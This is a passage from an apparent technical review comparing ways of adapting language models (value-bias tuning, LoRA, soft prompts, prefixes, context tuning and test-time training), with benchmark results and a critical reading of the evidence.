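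The comparison with full fine-tuning is much weaker evidence. It uses BERT-base and 300 examples of RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Over three seeds, tuning the value biases gave 58.5% accuracy (standard deviation 1.9 points), full fine-tuning gave 57.5% (2.2 points), and tuning all the biases gave 56.4%. Guessing gets about half of the answers right, and with 277 test examples the sampling error is around three points, so this test cannot show which method is better.

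The learning rate for full fine-tuning may also have been too high. Huang and colleagues list only one learning rate for RTE, 0.001. If they used it for full fine-tuning too, it was 50 times the rate that Jukić and Šnajder chose for BERT.

On OPT-6.7B, training value biases gave an average score of 76.0% over eleven tasks, compared with 72.2% for LoRA, which trained 30 times as many parameters. Almost nine-tenths of that lead comes from two tasks. On one of them, LoRA scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, so training may have had little effect. On the other, the score with value biases had a standard deviation of 10.5 points over three seeds. Across the remaining nine tasks, the two methods were nearly equal.

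### Soft prompts and examples in the prompt

With in-context learning, the user puts solved examples before the new question and trains nothing. Soft prompts and prefixes are trainable context vectors, like CAVIA's. A soft prompt replaces the text of the examples with vectors at the input, and a prefix supplies keys and values to every layer.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The model first reads the solved examples and computes a key and a value for each word in every layer. Gradient descent then adjusts these keys and values so that the model answers the examples better. Before the first gradient step, the method is identical to in-context learning. It resembles using a neural process's encoder to make a first guess at the context, then refining that guess with CAVIA's gradient steps.

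The context already contains the answers, so when the model trains on an example, the method hides the keys and values that came from that example. Otherwise the model could copy the answer instead of learning the task. The method also drops random parts of the context during training.

The main rival is test-time training, from a 2025 paper by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues. It trains a separate LoRA for every task on each example in turn, with the other examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracies in per cent on four benchmarks:

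- 26 language tasks with 16 examples each, using GPT-2
- MMLU, 57 exam subjects with 16 examples each, using a three-billion-parameter Llama model
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 reasoning tasks with 10 examples each, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model
- ARC, 400 puzzles about coloured grids with fewer than four examples on average, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model

| Method | Language tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC |
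|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.9 | 35.8 | 40.9 | 1.0 |
| In-context learning | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| LoRA | 42.8 | 40.1 | 51.7 | 13.5 |
| Soft prompt, 32 vectors | 41.4 | 39.2 | 50.8 | 12.0 |
| Prefix, as long as the examples | 41.1 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 20.5 |
| Test-time training | 44.1 | 43.6 | 57.8 | 23.8 |
| Context tuning of keys and values | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Test-time training, then context tuning | 47.6 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 25.8 |

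On the first three benchmarks, the standard deviation over five sets of examples was at most 1.6 points.

Fitting a context from scratch is not reliably better than showing the model the examples. On MMLU, in-context learning beat LoRA, soft prompts and prefixes. BIG-Bench Hard was tested with five newer models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. There, a 32-vector prefix scored 5 to 14 points below in-context learning, while context tuning scored 3 to 6 points above it.

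Context tuning and the long prefix train the same number of values, so size cannot explain the difference of three to five points between them. The better starting point alone does not explain it either, because context tuning without hidden examples and random dropping scored 41.0%, 40.2%, 51.4% and 21.0%, about the same as the long prefix. Preventing copying and overfitting during training seems to matter as much as where the context starts. On ARC, however, the method did better without hiding examples, reaching 23.8%, because hiding one of three or four removes too much information.

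Test-time training, which changes the model's weights, and context tuning, which changes the context, each solved 95 of 400 ARC puzzles. Context tuning took 26 seconds per puzzle and test-time training took 56. The two methods together solved 103. That difference is too small to be sure of with 400 puzzles, but the combination gained more than three points on the 26 language tasks. Lu and colleagues report that context tuning can still overfit on some tasks.

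A context can adapt a model only within limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor whose prior comes from its pretraining tasks. On this view, a prompt is evidence about which task is at hand. It can shift belief between tasks that the prior includes, but it cannot add a task to which the prior gives zero probability. Some of these limits can be overcome only by changing the model's weights. Soft prefixes are more flexible than text because they can push a network's activations into states that no sequence of words would produce. In small experiments, they were effective even on untrained networks.

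### Meta-learning the small learner

LoRA's usual starting point does not come from earlier tasks. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) combines LoRA with the hierarchical Bayesian approach to meta-learning. "Amortised" means that a shared, trained procedure produces the approximate distribution of each task's weights, which avoids a long separate calculation for each task. The low rank keeps the number of weights in that distribution manageable.

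MetaICL, a 2022 method by Sewon Min and colleagues, fine-tunes a whole model on many tasks with examples in the prompt to improve its in-context learning. It scored 43.3% on the 26 language tasks. Context tuning, which adapts to each task without first training across many, scored 44.2% with the same examples.

On ARC, the Llama model solved none of the test puzzles until Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 400 other puzzles. It then solved 13.3% of the test puzzles when shown each puzzle's examples, and adapting the context to each puzzle added 10.5 percentage points.
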